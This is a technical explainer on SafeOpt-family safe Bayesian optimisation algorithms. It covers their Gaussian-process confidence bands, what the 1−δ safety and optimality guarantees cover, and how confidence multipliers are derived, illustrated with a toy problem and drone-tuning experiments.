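# What the safety and optimality guarantees of SafeOpt-family algorithms actually promise

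## The problem, the model and the algorithm

SafeOpt is an algorithm that searches for the best input to an unknown function by trying one input at a time, with the requirement that no trial gives a value below a fixed safety threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and proved that, with high probability, it never violates the threshold and ends up close to the best input it could have reached safely. SafeOpt belongs to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for functions that take a lot of time or resources to evaluate. These methods update a statistical model of the function after each trial and use it to choose the next one. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) list robot controllers and deep brain stimulation among SafeOpt's applications, where a single bad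 trial can wreck a machine or hurt a patient.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used a SafeOpt-family algorithm on a small four-rotor drone. Two numbers, called gains, control how the drone moves to a new position. One sets how strongly it reacts to its distance from the target, and the other how strongly it reacts to its own speed. The right values depend on a proprietary on-board controller for which the researchers had no model, so they tested pairs of gains by flying the drone. They chose from a grid of 10,000 pairs, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, and scored each five-second flight on how well the drone carried out a one-metre change of position. They deliberately included some pairs that were certain to crash it. They started from (−0.4, −0.4), which flew badly but stably. They note that an ordinary Bayesian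 optimiser would start with (0.1, 0.1), where its model is most uncertain, and that this pair gives an unstable controller.

### The task

An unknown function f assigns a value to each input in a finite set D. In round t the algorithm picks an input x_t and observes y_t, which is f(x_t) plus random noise. An input x is safe if f(x) is at least the safety threshold h. The algorithm should find an input with as high a value as possible, and every input it tries must be safe. Safety depends on the true value f(x_t), so a safe input is still safe if its noisy reading falls below h.

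Safety here refers only to the score. Berkenkamp and colleagues could use a low score as a stand-in for a crash because an unstable controller typically performs much worse than a stable one, provided the flight lasts long enough. The engineer has to choose a score for which this is true, and the algorithm cannot check that choice.

The task is also stricter than ordinary constrained optimisation. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes feasibility constraints, which an optimiser can violate during the search without serious consequences, from safety constraints, where one violation may break the equipment or kill someone. SafeOpt is for cases where no violation is acceptable. Fiedler and colleagues argue that if a robot can fall over a few times and get up again, an algorithm that tolerates some crashes is the better tool, since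 it can explore more aggressively.

To start, the algorithm needs a seed set S_0 of one or more inputs already known to be safe. For the drone, the seed was the poor but stable pair of gains. In the robot-arm experiment in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), it was the manufacturer's default gains, and the search scaled each of them by a factor between 0 and 1.2. The seed must also score above the safety threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that if the threshold equalled the initial controller's score, the algorithm could never certify a neighbour under the rule for enlarging the safe set, described below.

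### Gaussian process regression

After a few trials, the algorithm has to estimate the value at inputs it has never tried, and how far off each estimate might be. SafeOpt gets both from Gaussian process regression, the standard choice in the field. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 hardware studies and names only one that used a different model.

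A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite number of inputs, and the function's values there follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix it: a mean function, which SafeOpt takes to be zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance of the values at x and x′. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe a kernel intuitively as a function that takes two inputs and returns their similarity. Their first example is the squared-exponential kernel, which for inputs on a line and a width of 1 is

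k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²).

It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.78 at a distance of half a unit, 0.37 at one unit and 0.02 at two. In the model, a measurement at one input therefore gives a good deal of information about inputs half a unit away and almost none about inputs two units away.

For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, with a length-scale of 0.05 for each gain. Under that kernel, the scores of two controllers correlate at 0.48 if one gain differs by 0.05, and at 0.14 if it differs by 0.1. This choice is cautious because it assumes that a small change in a gain can greatly change the flight, but it means that each flight gives the model information about only a small part of the grid.

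Suppose now that t trials at x_1, …, x_t have given the measurements y_1, …, y_t, which make up the vector y_t in the formulas below. Write K_t for the t-by-t matrix of kernel values between the tried inputs, k_t(x) for the column of kernel values between x and the tried inputs, I for the identity matrix and σ² for the variance of the noise. The updated, or posterior, distribution at x has the mean and variance

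μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x).

The mean at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend on how similar x is to each tried input and on how much the tried inputs duplicate one another. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and shrinks according to how informative the trials are about x. For a fixed kernel and noise level, it depends only on where the trials took place, not on the measured values, so a surprising measurement does not increase it.

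The rest of this section uses a toy problem. The inputs are the 17 points from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, the hidden function is f(x) = exp(−x²), a single bump of height 1 at zero, and the threshold is h = 0.3. The safe inputs are therefore those from −1 to 1. The seed is the input 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model uses the kernel above. One trial at the seed returns 1.00. The table gives the posterior at a few inputs, with lower and upper bounds two standard deviations either side of the mean.

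| Input | True value | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 | −0.49 | 2.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −1.08 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.93 | −1.50 | 2.23 |

The posterior at −0.25, −0.5 and so on is the same by symmetry.

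### Two measures of how wild a function can be

No algorithm can infer that an untried input is safe if the function can change arbitrarily from one input to the next. SafeOpt therefore relies on two numbers that limit how the function can behave, and the user has to supply both.

One of them is a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Every kernel generates such a space, which contains the weighted sums of kernel bumps, a_1 k(·, x_1) + a_2 k(·, x_2) + …, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is the total of a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs (i, j), including i = j. The hidden function in the toy problem is one bump with weight 1, so its norm is 1.

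Two other functions show what the norm measures. A function that is 1 at both 0 and 0.5 can be built from two bumps at those points with weights of about 0.56 each, and its norm is 1.06. For a function that is 1 at 0 and −1 at 0.5, the same two bumps need weights of about 4.52 and −4.52, and the norm is 3.01. Both functions have the same size at the two points, but the second has a larger norm because it changes quickly over a distance at which the kernel treats inputs as similar. The norm therefore depends on the kernel, and the same function will have a different norm if the user picks a narrower or wider one. The RKHS norm bound B is an assumed upper limit on the norm. Sui and colleagues note that some finite bound always exists for a finite set of inputs and a broad class of kernels. The difficulty is therefore choosing a value that is large enough.

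The other number is the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the inputs. The bump exp(−x²) has a steepest slope of just under 0.86, so L = 0.86 is valid for it. If its value at 0 is 1, its value at 0.5 cannot be lower than 0.57. (It is in fact 0.78.)

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) explains that the norm bound B is also a Lipschitz constant if the distance between x and x′ is defined by the kernel, as the square root of k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′). In the toy problem, this distance between 0 and 0.5 is 0.67, so a norm bound of 1 limits the function's change between them to 0.67, while L = 0.86 limits it to 0.43. The original SafeOpt still requires L separately. It uses B to help set the width of the confidence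 band, and L to infer which other inputs are safe from those already known to be safe.

### One round of SafeOpt

Each round begins with the confidence band. At every input the algorithm forms the interval

Q_t(x) = [μ_{t−1}(x) − b_t σ_{t−1}(x), μ_{t−1}(x) + b_t σ_{t−1}(x)],

where b_t is the confidence multiplier, the number of posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean. The table used b_t = 2 for illustration. How large b_t must be for the band to contain the true function everywhere and in every round is a question in its own right, and the safety of the whole procedure hangs on it.

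The algorithm then intersects the new interval with all the earlier ones, so C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x). Before the first trial, C_0(x) is [h, ∞) for inputs in the seed set, whose values are known to be at least h, and the whole real line for all others. The ends of C_t(x) are the lower bound l_t(x) and the upper bound u_t(x), and the gap between them is the width w_t(x). The posterior's own lower bound at an input can fall from one round to the next, but because of the intersection, l_t(x) never decreases and u_t(x) never increases. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that this step keeps the safe set from shrinking between rounds, which the proofs need.

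Next the algorithm enlarges the safe set S_t, the set of inputs it has certified as safe by round t. An input x′ gets in if some input x that was already certified satisfies

l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If the band is right, f(x) is at least l_t(x). If L is right, f(x′) is lower than f(x) by at most L · d(x, x′). The conclusion that f(x′) is at least h needs both assumptions. The rule also explains why the true value at a seed must be above h. In the first round, the lower bound at a seed is h, so the left-hand side is below h for any other input and the algorithm can only try a seed. If the true value there were exactly h, no amount of measuring would justify a higher lower bound, and the search could not move beyond the seed.

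In the toy problem, the lower bound at 0 is 0.79 after the first trial, which is 0.49 above the threshold. The algorithm assumes that the function changes by at most 0.86 per unit of distance, the Lipschitz constant L, so it can certify inputs up to 0.57 away. These are −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. It certifies them only because of L, since the model's own lower bounds are below the threshold, at 0.22 for input 0.25 and −0.49 for input 0.5. The drone experiments dropped L and judged each input by its own lower bound, which affects what one can prove.

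Having settled where it may go, the algorithm decides where it is worth going, and for this it picks out two overlapping subsets of S_t. The maximisers are the certified inputs that might still be the optimum: those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound anywhere in S_t. If the upper bound of x lies below the lower bound of some other certified input, x cannot be the best and drops out. The expanders are the certified inputs that might enlarge the safe set. To find them the algorithm reasons optimistically: it asks whether, if the value at x turned out as high as its upper bound, at least one uncertified input x′ would pass the test, that is, whether

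u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

for some x′ outside S_t. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), where the inputs are the settings of a wireless network, trying an expander can mean probing an area with possibly poorer coverage, while trying a maximiser means going after better received signal.

The algorithm then measures at whichever expander or maximiser has the widest interval w_t(x), updates the posterior and starts the next round.

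SafeOpt samples expanders because a better region may lie beyond the current safe set. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler rule that always tries the certified input with the highest upper bound. On random test functions, it did worse on average than SafeOpt. The rule passes over inputs at the edge of the safe set whose values are barely above the threshold, so it sometimes never reaches the better region beyond them. Sampling the most uncertain input in all of S_t would avoid this problem, but Berkenkamp and colleagues object that it wastes trials on inputs that can neither improve the optimum nor extend the safe set.

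In the toy problem, all five certified inputs are now both expanders and maximisers. The intervals are widest at −0.5 and 0.5, where the width is 2.53, so the second trial goes to one of them, say 0.5. Suppose it returns 0.78. The lower bound at 0.5 rises from −0.49 to 0.58, which is enough to certify inputs within a distance of 0.33 from 0.5, so the algorithm certifies 0.75. The interval at −0.5 is now the widest, so the third trial goes there.

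Progress then slows. The input 1 is safe, with a true value of 0.37, but to certify it from 0.75 the algorithm needs a lower bound of at least 0.515 at 0.75, where the true value is 0.57. The bound can therefore be at most 0.055 below the true value, which takes roughly a dozen readings at 0.75 with this much noise. Near the threshold, the safe set grows only as fast as repeated measurements shrink the error, and some safe inputs may never be certified.

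At any point the user can ask for a recommendation, and SafeOpt returns the certified input with the highest lower bound. After two trials in the toy problem, that input is 0, which happens to be the true optimum. The criterion is cautious because it ranks a well-measured input above one with a slightly higher posterior mean but a wide interval. The loop has no built-in end, but the user can choose an accuracy ε and stop once the widest interval among expanders and maximisers is no wider than ε.

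### Successors and notation

This report refers repeatedly to three later algorithms. SafeOpt-MC (Berkenkamp et al., 2016) separates safety from performance and allows several safety constraints, each with its own unknown function. StageOpt (Sui, Zhuang et al., 2018, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*) first uses its trials to enlarge the safe set, and only then searches for the optimum inside it. GoOSE (Turchetta et al.) is an add-on that takes suggestions from any optimiser, safe or not, and explores only as much as it needs to determine whether the suggested input is safe.

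The papers on these algorithms share most of their notation, but they define β differently. Our b_t is the square root of β_t in the 2015 SafeOpt paper and the square root of β_n in the SafeOpt-MC paper. In the StageOpt and GoOSE papers, and in the one by Fiedler and colleagues, it is β_t itself. For the drone experiment, the first report gives the setting as β_n = 2 and the 2016 paper gives it as √β_n = 2, although the band is the same in both. A reader who carries a value of β from one paper to another without checking for the root may get a band of the wrong width, and if it is too narrow, the algorithm will certify inputs that it has no grounds to call safe. The norm bound also differs, since B limits the square of the norm in the 2015 paper and the norm itself in the SafeOpt-MC paper.

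## What holding with probability one minus delta covers

The 2015 theorem by Sui and colleagues applies to a finite input set D under four conditions:

- The function f has Lipschitz constant L, and its squared RKHS norm is at most B.
- The noise in each reading has mean zero, whatever has happened so far in the run, and its size never exceeds σ, the noise level in the model.
- The seed set S_0 contains at least one input, and every input in it has a true value of at least h.
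- The confidence multiplier follows b_t² = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ). Here γ_t is the maximum information gain, the most that t noisy measurements can reveal about the function under the model.

Choose any accuracy ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements are then true:

1. Safety: f(x_t) ≥ h for every round t ≥ 1.
2. Optimality: f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every round t ≥ t*.

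The input x̂_t is the recommendation in round t, the certified input with the highest lower bound. The benchmark f*_ε is the highest value among the inputs that the algorithm could certify step by step from the seed set if it knew the function to within ε. The waiting time t* is the smallest positive integer for which

t* / (b_{t*}² γ_{t*}) ≥ C_1 (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε², with C_1 = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²),

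where |R̄_0(S_0)| is the number of inputs that the algorithm could certify if it knew the function without error.

Two of the theorem's conditions are easy to misjudge. Sui and colleagues' problem setup requires only that the seed set contain at least one safe input, but the theorem requires every seed to be safe because the algorithm may try any of them. The theorem also requires bounded noise, which excludes Gaussian noise, although the model assumes Gaussian noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues later proved a version for sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

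### One event behind both statements

Probability enters the theorem only through the good event, in which the confidence band contains the true function at every input and in every round. The formula for b_t gives this event a probability of at least 1 − δ. Whenever it occurs, every certified input is safe and the recommendation is within ε of the benchmark from round t* on. A user who sets δ = 0.01 therefore gets both guarantees together with probability at least 99%. With two separate 99% guarantees, the chance that at least one fails could be up to 2%.

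The user has to fix δ in advance, because b_t depends on δ and affects which inputs the algorithm tries. Neither the choice of inputs nor the good event depends on the accuracy ε, so in a run where the good event occurs, the optimality statement is true for every ε at once, each with its own benchmark and t*.

The good event is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The search can stay safe even if the band misses the function at an input that plays no part in it, or if the true value lies above the upper bound. So the chance of a violation is at most δ and can be much lower. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a valid band and δ = 0.01 on 100 test functions, 10,000 times each, and saw no violations. Safety alone is also easy to guarantee, since an algorithm that measured one seed over and over would satisfy the first statement with certainty, but the second statement rules out such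 an algorithm.

### The noise is random and the function is fixed

The probability 1 − δ is taken over the noise. Fiedler and colleagues explain that the function is fixed but unknown, and chance enters only through the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound. The adversary may know the algorithm and every setting, but not how the noise will turn out. Whatever function the adversary picks, the probability that the noise leads to a violation is at most δ.

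The theorem also covers the case without noise. If a fixed rule breaks ties, nothing in such a run is random, so the good event has probability 0 or 1. The theorem guarantees a probability of at least 1 − δ, so the probability must be 1. This shows that δ allows only for misleading readings, not for a function that breaks the assumptions.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved both Bayesian and fixed-function guarantees for an optimiser without safety constraints, and SafeOpt takes its band from the fixed-function result. In the Bayesian result for a finite input set, the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and the probability covers this draw as well as the noise. The multiplier is then given by b_t² = 2 log(|D| t² π² / (6δ)). This is convenient because it does not contain the norm bound B, which is hard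 to choose.

The Bayesian guarantee bounds the probability of a violation only on average over the prior. Suppose the prior consists of 100 equally likely functions, and the algorithm violates the threshold in every run on one of them and never on the other 99. A Bayesian guarantee with δ = 0.01 holds. The fixed-function guarantee does not, and on a machine whose score follows that one function, every run violates the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with a constant multiplier of 2, which has no proof behind it. SafeOpt violated the threshold in 3.95% of runs on average over their 100 functions, and in 28.62% of runs on the worst function.

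Srinivas and colleagues point out that the theorem for a fixed function and the theorem for functions drawn from the prior don't cover each other. Functions drawn from the prior are rougher than those the norm bound admits, and on a continuous domain their norm is infinite with probability one. On a finite set the norm is finite, but if the kernel matrix is invertible, the average squared norm of a random draw equals the number of inputs. That average is 17 in the toy problem, where the hidden bump has a norm of 1, and 10,000 on the drone's grid. Someone who takes the prior literally would therefore need a very large B.

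In simulations, Sui and colleagues drew 100 functions from the prior on a 50-by-50 grid and started from 100 random safe seeds for each. They found that SafeOpt was very unlikely to sample below the threshold. This is good evidence about the average function under the prior, but little evidence about the worst function within a given norm bound.

Some researchers deliberately accept the weaker guarantee. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown function as random, generate many random functions that fit the readings, and use the lowest and highest values at each input as the edges of the band. Their method requires no norm bound and can handle functions with jumps. They acknowledge that worst-case guarantees are desirable when safety is paramount, and that this kind of approach gives them up.

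### A whole run compared with a single step

The safety statement covers all rounds together, which is far stronger than a guarantee for each round separately. If each round carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n rounds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Trials | Chance of some violation, 1% independent risk per trial | Chance of some violation, δ = 1% for the run | Average chance per trial of the first violation, δ = 1% for the run |
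|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| 30 | 26% | at most 1% | at most 0.033% |
| 100 | 63% | at most 1% | at most 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | at most 1% | at most 0.001% |

The last column concerns the first violation because a run can have only one, so these chances add up to at most 1%. If the good event fails, the theorem allows all 100 trials to be unsafe, so the expected number of unsafe trials could be as high as 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as with a 1% risk per trial. The joint guarantee concentrates the risk in a few bad runs, which is preferable if the first crash destroys the machine.

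Treating the trials as independent is a simplification, because the trials in a run share one function and one set of data. Without that assumption, a 1% risk per trial could mean anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one violation in 100 trials. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance overall would require cutting the risk per trial to 0.01%.

In their Bayesian proof, Srinivas and colleagues make a finite δ cover infinitely many rounds by giving round t a fraction 6/(π²t²) of it. The first round gets 61% of δ, the second 15%, the third 7%, and all the shares add up to exactly δ. Each round's share is smaller than the last, so the band has to widen slowly. The fixed-function theorem is proved differently, but its multiplier also grows with t.

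Tokmak and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for each iteration separately. In their experiments, they allow a 10% risk that the next trial is unsafe, plus a 0.1% risk that their sample of random functions was unrepresentative. They tuned a real pendulum in 20 iterations without a violation. If each trial had an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 20 trials would be 88%, so their result was much better than the theorem promises. Constant multipliers have a similar weakness because, according to Berkenkamp and colleagues, using them roughly corresponds to limiting the risk per iteration.

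The joint guarantee also covers only one run. A company that tunes 100 machines independently, each with δ = 0.01, could again face a 63% chance that at least one of them violates its threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues deal with a related case, in which one drone has to fly at several speeds. They include the speed in the model as a context, a variable that the algorithm does not choose, and measure the information gain over inputs and contexts together. One δ then covers every speed, whereas a separate search for each speed would give separate guarantees. This holds only if the algorithm never meets a context for which it doesn't already know a safe input.

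### One delta for several constraints

SafeOpt-MC uses the same idea for constraints. In one drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues limited the angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second and also set a minimum performance. An input is safe only if all the constraint functions g_1, …, g_q are at least zero there. A separate band for each function would need a separate δ.

Berkenkamp and colleagues combine the performance and constraint functions into one function F(x, i) by adding an input i, where F(x, 0) is the performance f(x) and F(x, i) is the constraint g_i(x) for i from 1 to q. Because F is a single function on a larger input set, a single band can cover it. The good event is now that this band contains F for every x, every i and every round, and it again has probability at least 1 − δ. On that event, all constraints hold in all rounds, and the recommendation is near-optimal from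 the waiting time on.

Combining the functions into F widens the band. Every trial now returns q + 1 readings, so the information gain in the multiplier grows faster. The norm bound also has to cover F as a whole. If the kernel treats the functions as unrelated, their squared norms add, so three functions with norm 1 give an F with norm about 1.73.

In *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the risk grows with the number of constraints. The method assumes that the q constraints are independent and gives each a probability of 1 − δ, so a candidate is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^q. For five constraints and δ = 0.01, this bound is 95.1%. Adding up the five risks without assuming independence would still give 95%, so the assumption raises the bound very little here.

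### What the safety statement leaves out

**Severity.** The condition f(x_t) ≥ h is either true or false, and the theorem puts no limit on how far below h a value may fall once the good event has failed. The certification rule does give a partial answer. Suppose the algorithm certifies x′ from x, but the lower bound at x is too high by an amount e. If L is correct, then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) = l_t(x) − e − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h − e.

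The shortfall is therefore no larger than e, the error in the lower bound. In the toy problem, the input 1.25 is unsafe because its true value is 0.21 and the threshold is 0.3. To certify it from the input 1, the algorithm would need a lower bound of 0.515 at 1, about 0.15 above the true value there, and the trial would then fall short by 0.09. But the theorem does not bound e. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) gives a high-probability bound on the sum of all shortfalls over the run, but its algorithm is more permissive and can use the upper confidence bound to decide what is safe.

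The safe set never shrinks, so an input wrongly certified as safe stays in it. The algorithm stops trying that input once the input's upper bound drops below h, because it is then neither an expander nor a maximiser. But the false lower bound that certified it remains and can keep other unsafe inputs in the set. Intervals from different rounds may also fail to overlap, and the published pseudocode doesn't cover that case.

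The theorem does not guarantee that readings stay above the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues give an example in which the noise is either plus or minus a fixed amount, with equal probability. With noise of ±0.1 in the toy problem, the safe input 1, whose true value is 0.37, returns either 0.47 or 0.27, so half of its readings are below the threshold of 0.3. The unsafe input 1.25 returns 0.31, which is above the threshold, half of the time.

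Such false alarms are likely in practice, because the search often samples near the edge of the safe set. They can also be disruptive if each one triggers an emergency stop. For their own algorithm, which certifies inputs from single readings using L and a bound on the noise, Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise bound in the certification rule. Every newly certified input then has a true value at least one noise bound above h, so no reading there can fall below h. In SafeOpt, raising the threshold would have the same effect. A threshold of 0.4 in the toy problem would eliminate the false alarms but would also exclude the input 1. If the noise is Gaussian, no finite margin eliminates false alarms entirely.

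**Drift.** SafeOpt assumes that f does not change over time. If a motor wears out or a battery runs down during the search, earlier readings no longer describe the current function, but SafeOpt keeps using the lower bounds it derived from them. The noise term cannot account for a steady decline because the noise must have mean zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention battery level as a possible context, which would help when the cause of the drift is known and measurable.

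The guarantees above assume that L, B, the kernel, the noise bound and the seed set are right, and δ does not cover the chance that one of them is wrong. The norm bound B causes the most trouble. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical value for B. An engineer who is 90% sure of the assumptions and sets δ to 1% can only infer a safety probability of about 89%. Reducing δ to one in a million would raise this to just under 90%.

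## The confidence band that makes the safety clause true

The probability of the good event depends on the confidence multiplier b_t. If b_t is too small, the band misses the true function more often than δ allows. If it is too large, the band is so wide that the algorithm may never certify anything beyond the seed.

### Why an interval at one input is not enough

If the Gaussian process model is right, the true value at an input lies within 1.96 posterior standard deviations of the mean with probability 95%, and within 2.58 with probability 99%. But these probabilities apply to a single input at a single step. On the drone's grid of 10,000 pairs of gains, 95% intervals would miss the true score at 500 pairs on average, and SafeOpt might rely on any of those 500 intervals.

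Measuring the same input repeatedly also makes an error more likely. Suppose an algorithm takes repeated readings of one input with Gaussian noise, and computes the usual 95% interval around the average after each reading. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. The chance that at least one misses is about 25% over the first 20 readings and 37% over the first 100, and it approaches 100% if the readings go on forever. Widening the intervals by a constant factor doesn't prevent this, because a running sum of independent noise eventually exceeds any fixed number of its standard deviations. SafeOpt is especially vulnerable because it keeps the highest lower bound from any round, so a single misleading round can leave that bound too high. Near the threshold, it also keeps measuring until the lower bound is high enough, which tends to happen when noise has pushed the readings up.

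A subtler problem is that SafeOpt picks each input after seeing the earlier readings. If all the inputs were fixed in advance, the posterior mean would be a weighted sum of the readings with fixed weights, and standard bounds for such sums would apply. In SafeOpt, the readings affect which inputs count as expanders and maximisers, and so where the next trial takes place, which makes the weights depend on the noise. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) compares the two cases. For inputs fixed in advance, and under suitable conditions on the kernel, the multiplier needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of readings, while the standard multiplier for inputs chosen along the way grows with the square root of the maximum information gain.

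### From 812 standard deviations to about five

SafeOpt's original multiplier comes from Srinivas and colleagues:

b_t² = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ).

Suppose B = 1, γ_t = 5, t = 20 and δ = 0.01. Then t/δ is 2,000, its logarithm is 7.60, and the cube of that is 439, which makes b_t² about 658,700. The band therefore extends about 812 posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean.

In the toy problem, certifying the seed's nearest neighbour requires a lower bound of 0.515 at the seed, where the true value is 1. Even if the multiplier stayed at 812, this would take about 28,000 readings of the seed. Raising the norm bound B from 1 to 100 widens the band by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Almost all of the width comes from the constant of 300 and the cubed logarithm in the formula.

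In 2017, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a much smaller multiplier, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as the one that analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms now use most often:

b_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))).

In this formula, B bounds the norm itself instead of its square. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Noise that never exceeds R in size meets this condition. The regularisation λ is the noise variance that the user enters into the Gaussian process model (σ² in the earlier formulas). It must be greater than 1, though it can equal 1 if the kernel is positive definite.

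A third multiplier avoids both this condition and the information gain:

b_t = B + (R/√λ) √(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + K/λ)),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs tried so far and det is the determinant. Half of the log-determinant is the information that the actual trials have revealed, which can never exceed the maximum information gain. The formula holds for any λ above zero, and a computer can evaluate it from the list of tried inputs. Fiedler and colleagues trace it to Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2012. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, gave a simpler proof and noted that the literature on kernel methods for sequential decisions had largely overlooked the result.

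The formula displayed in Fiedler and colleagues' paper mistakenly omits a square root on the determinant, which doubles the log-determinant term. The resulting band is still valid, but wider than necessary.

The next table compares the multipliers for a case that meets all their conditions. The noise lies between −1 and 1, so R = 1, and we set λ = 1, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, with 20 readings and an information gain of 5. The table includes the multiplier from the SafeOpt-MC paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which is B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)) for a single function.

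| Multiplier | Standard deviations either side |
|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, as used in SafeOpt | 812 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, for SafeOpt-MC | 14.0 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 5.6 |
| Log-determinant, most informative inputs possible | 5.4 |
| Log-determinant, all 20 readings at one input | 4.5 |

All five give joint guarantees. The difference between 812 and 5 comes entirely from better proofs.

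A smaller multiplier does not always mean a narrower band, however, because λ also changes the posterior standard deviation. Suppose the noise has R = 0.1, as in the toy problem, and the algorithm measures a single input. The log-determinant formula with B = 1 and δ = 0.01 then gives:

| Readings | Multiplier, λ = 0.01 | Half-width of band, λ = 0.01 | Multiplier, λ = 1 | Half-width of band, λ = 1 |
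|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.72 | 0.47 | 1.31 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 5.10 | 0.11 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.55 | 0.018 | 1.40 | 0.044 |

With λ = 1 the multiplier is about a quarter as large, yet the band is two to three times as wide.

The band can also be invalid if its multiplier is derived for one λ and the model uses another. Berkenkamp and colleagues derive their formula from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem, which requires λ to be at least 1, but their model sets λ to σ², which is 0.01 when σ = 0.1. In the toy problem, their formula gives a multiplier of 2.13 after the first reading, while the log-determinant formula gives 4.72. With the smaller multiplier and Gaussian noise, the true value at the seed lies outside the band in about 3% of runs, although δ is 1%. Their formula is valid if σ is at least 0.36, because 4σ is then larger than the √2 that the log-determinant bound requires.

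Even a valid multiplier of 4.72 slows the toy search. With b_t = 2, the algorithm certifies four new inputs after the first reading of 1.00 at the seed. With 4.72, the lower bound at the seed is 0.52, just above the 0.515 required, and the algorithm certifies only −0.25 and 0.25.

### Why the log-determinant bound holds

The posterior mean at an input x can be wrong for two reasons. It is pulled towards zero, the prior mean, and this error is at most B σ_t(x), where σ_t(x) is the posterior standard deviation. The noise in the readings causes the other error, which is at most N_t σ_t(x)/√λ. If ε is the list of noise values so far, then

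N_t² = εᵀ K (K + λI)⁻¹ ε.

These two limits involve no probability and hold at every input. The single number N_t therefore controls the noise error everywhere, so the number of inputs does not appear in the multiplier. The remaining step is to show that N_t stays small in all rounds.

The argument is easiest to follow if the algorithm measures only one input, with k(x, x) = 1. Then N_t² = S_t²/(t + λ), where S_t is the sum of the first t noise values, ε_1 to ε_t. A gambler starts with a stake of 1, chooses a number θ, and multiplies the stake by exp(θε_t/R − θ²/2) after each reading t. The condition on the noise means that this factor averages at most 1, whatever has happened before, so the stake is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever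 turning 1 into 100.

A large noise sum would make the gambler rich, but only with the right θ, which nobody knows in advance. The gambler therefore spreads the stake over all values of θ, following a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The total fortune after t readings is

M_t = (1 + t/λ)^(−1/2) exp(S_t² / (2R²(t + λ))).

By Ville's inequality, M_t stays below 1/δ in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms gives

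S_t²/(t + λ) < R² (2 log(1/δ) + log(1 + t/λ)),

and log(1 + t/λ) is the log-determinant for a single input.

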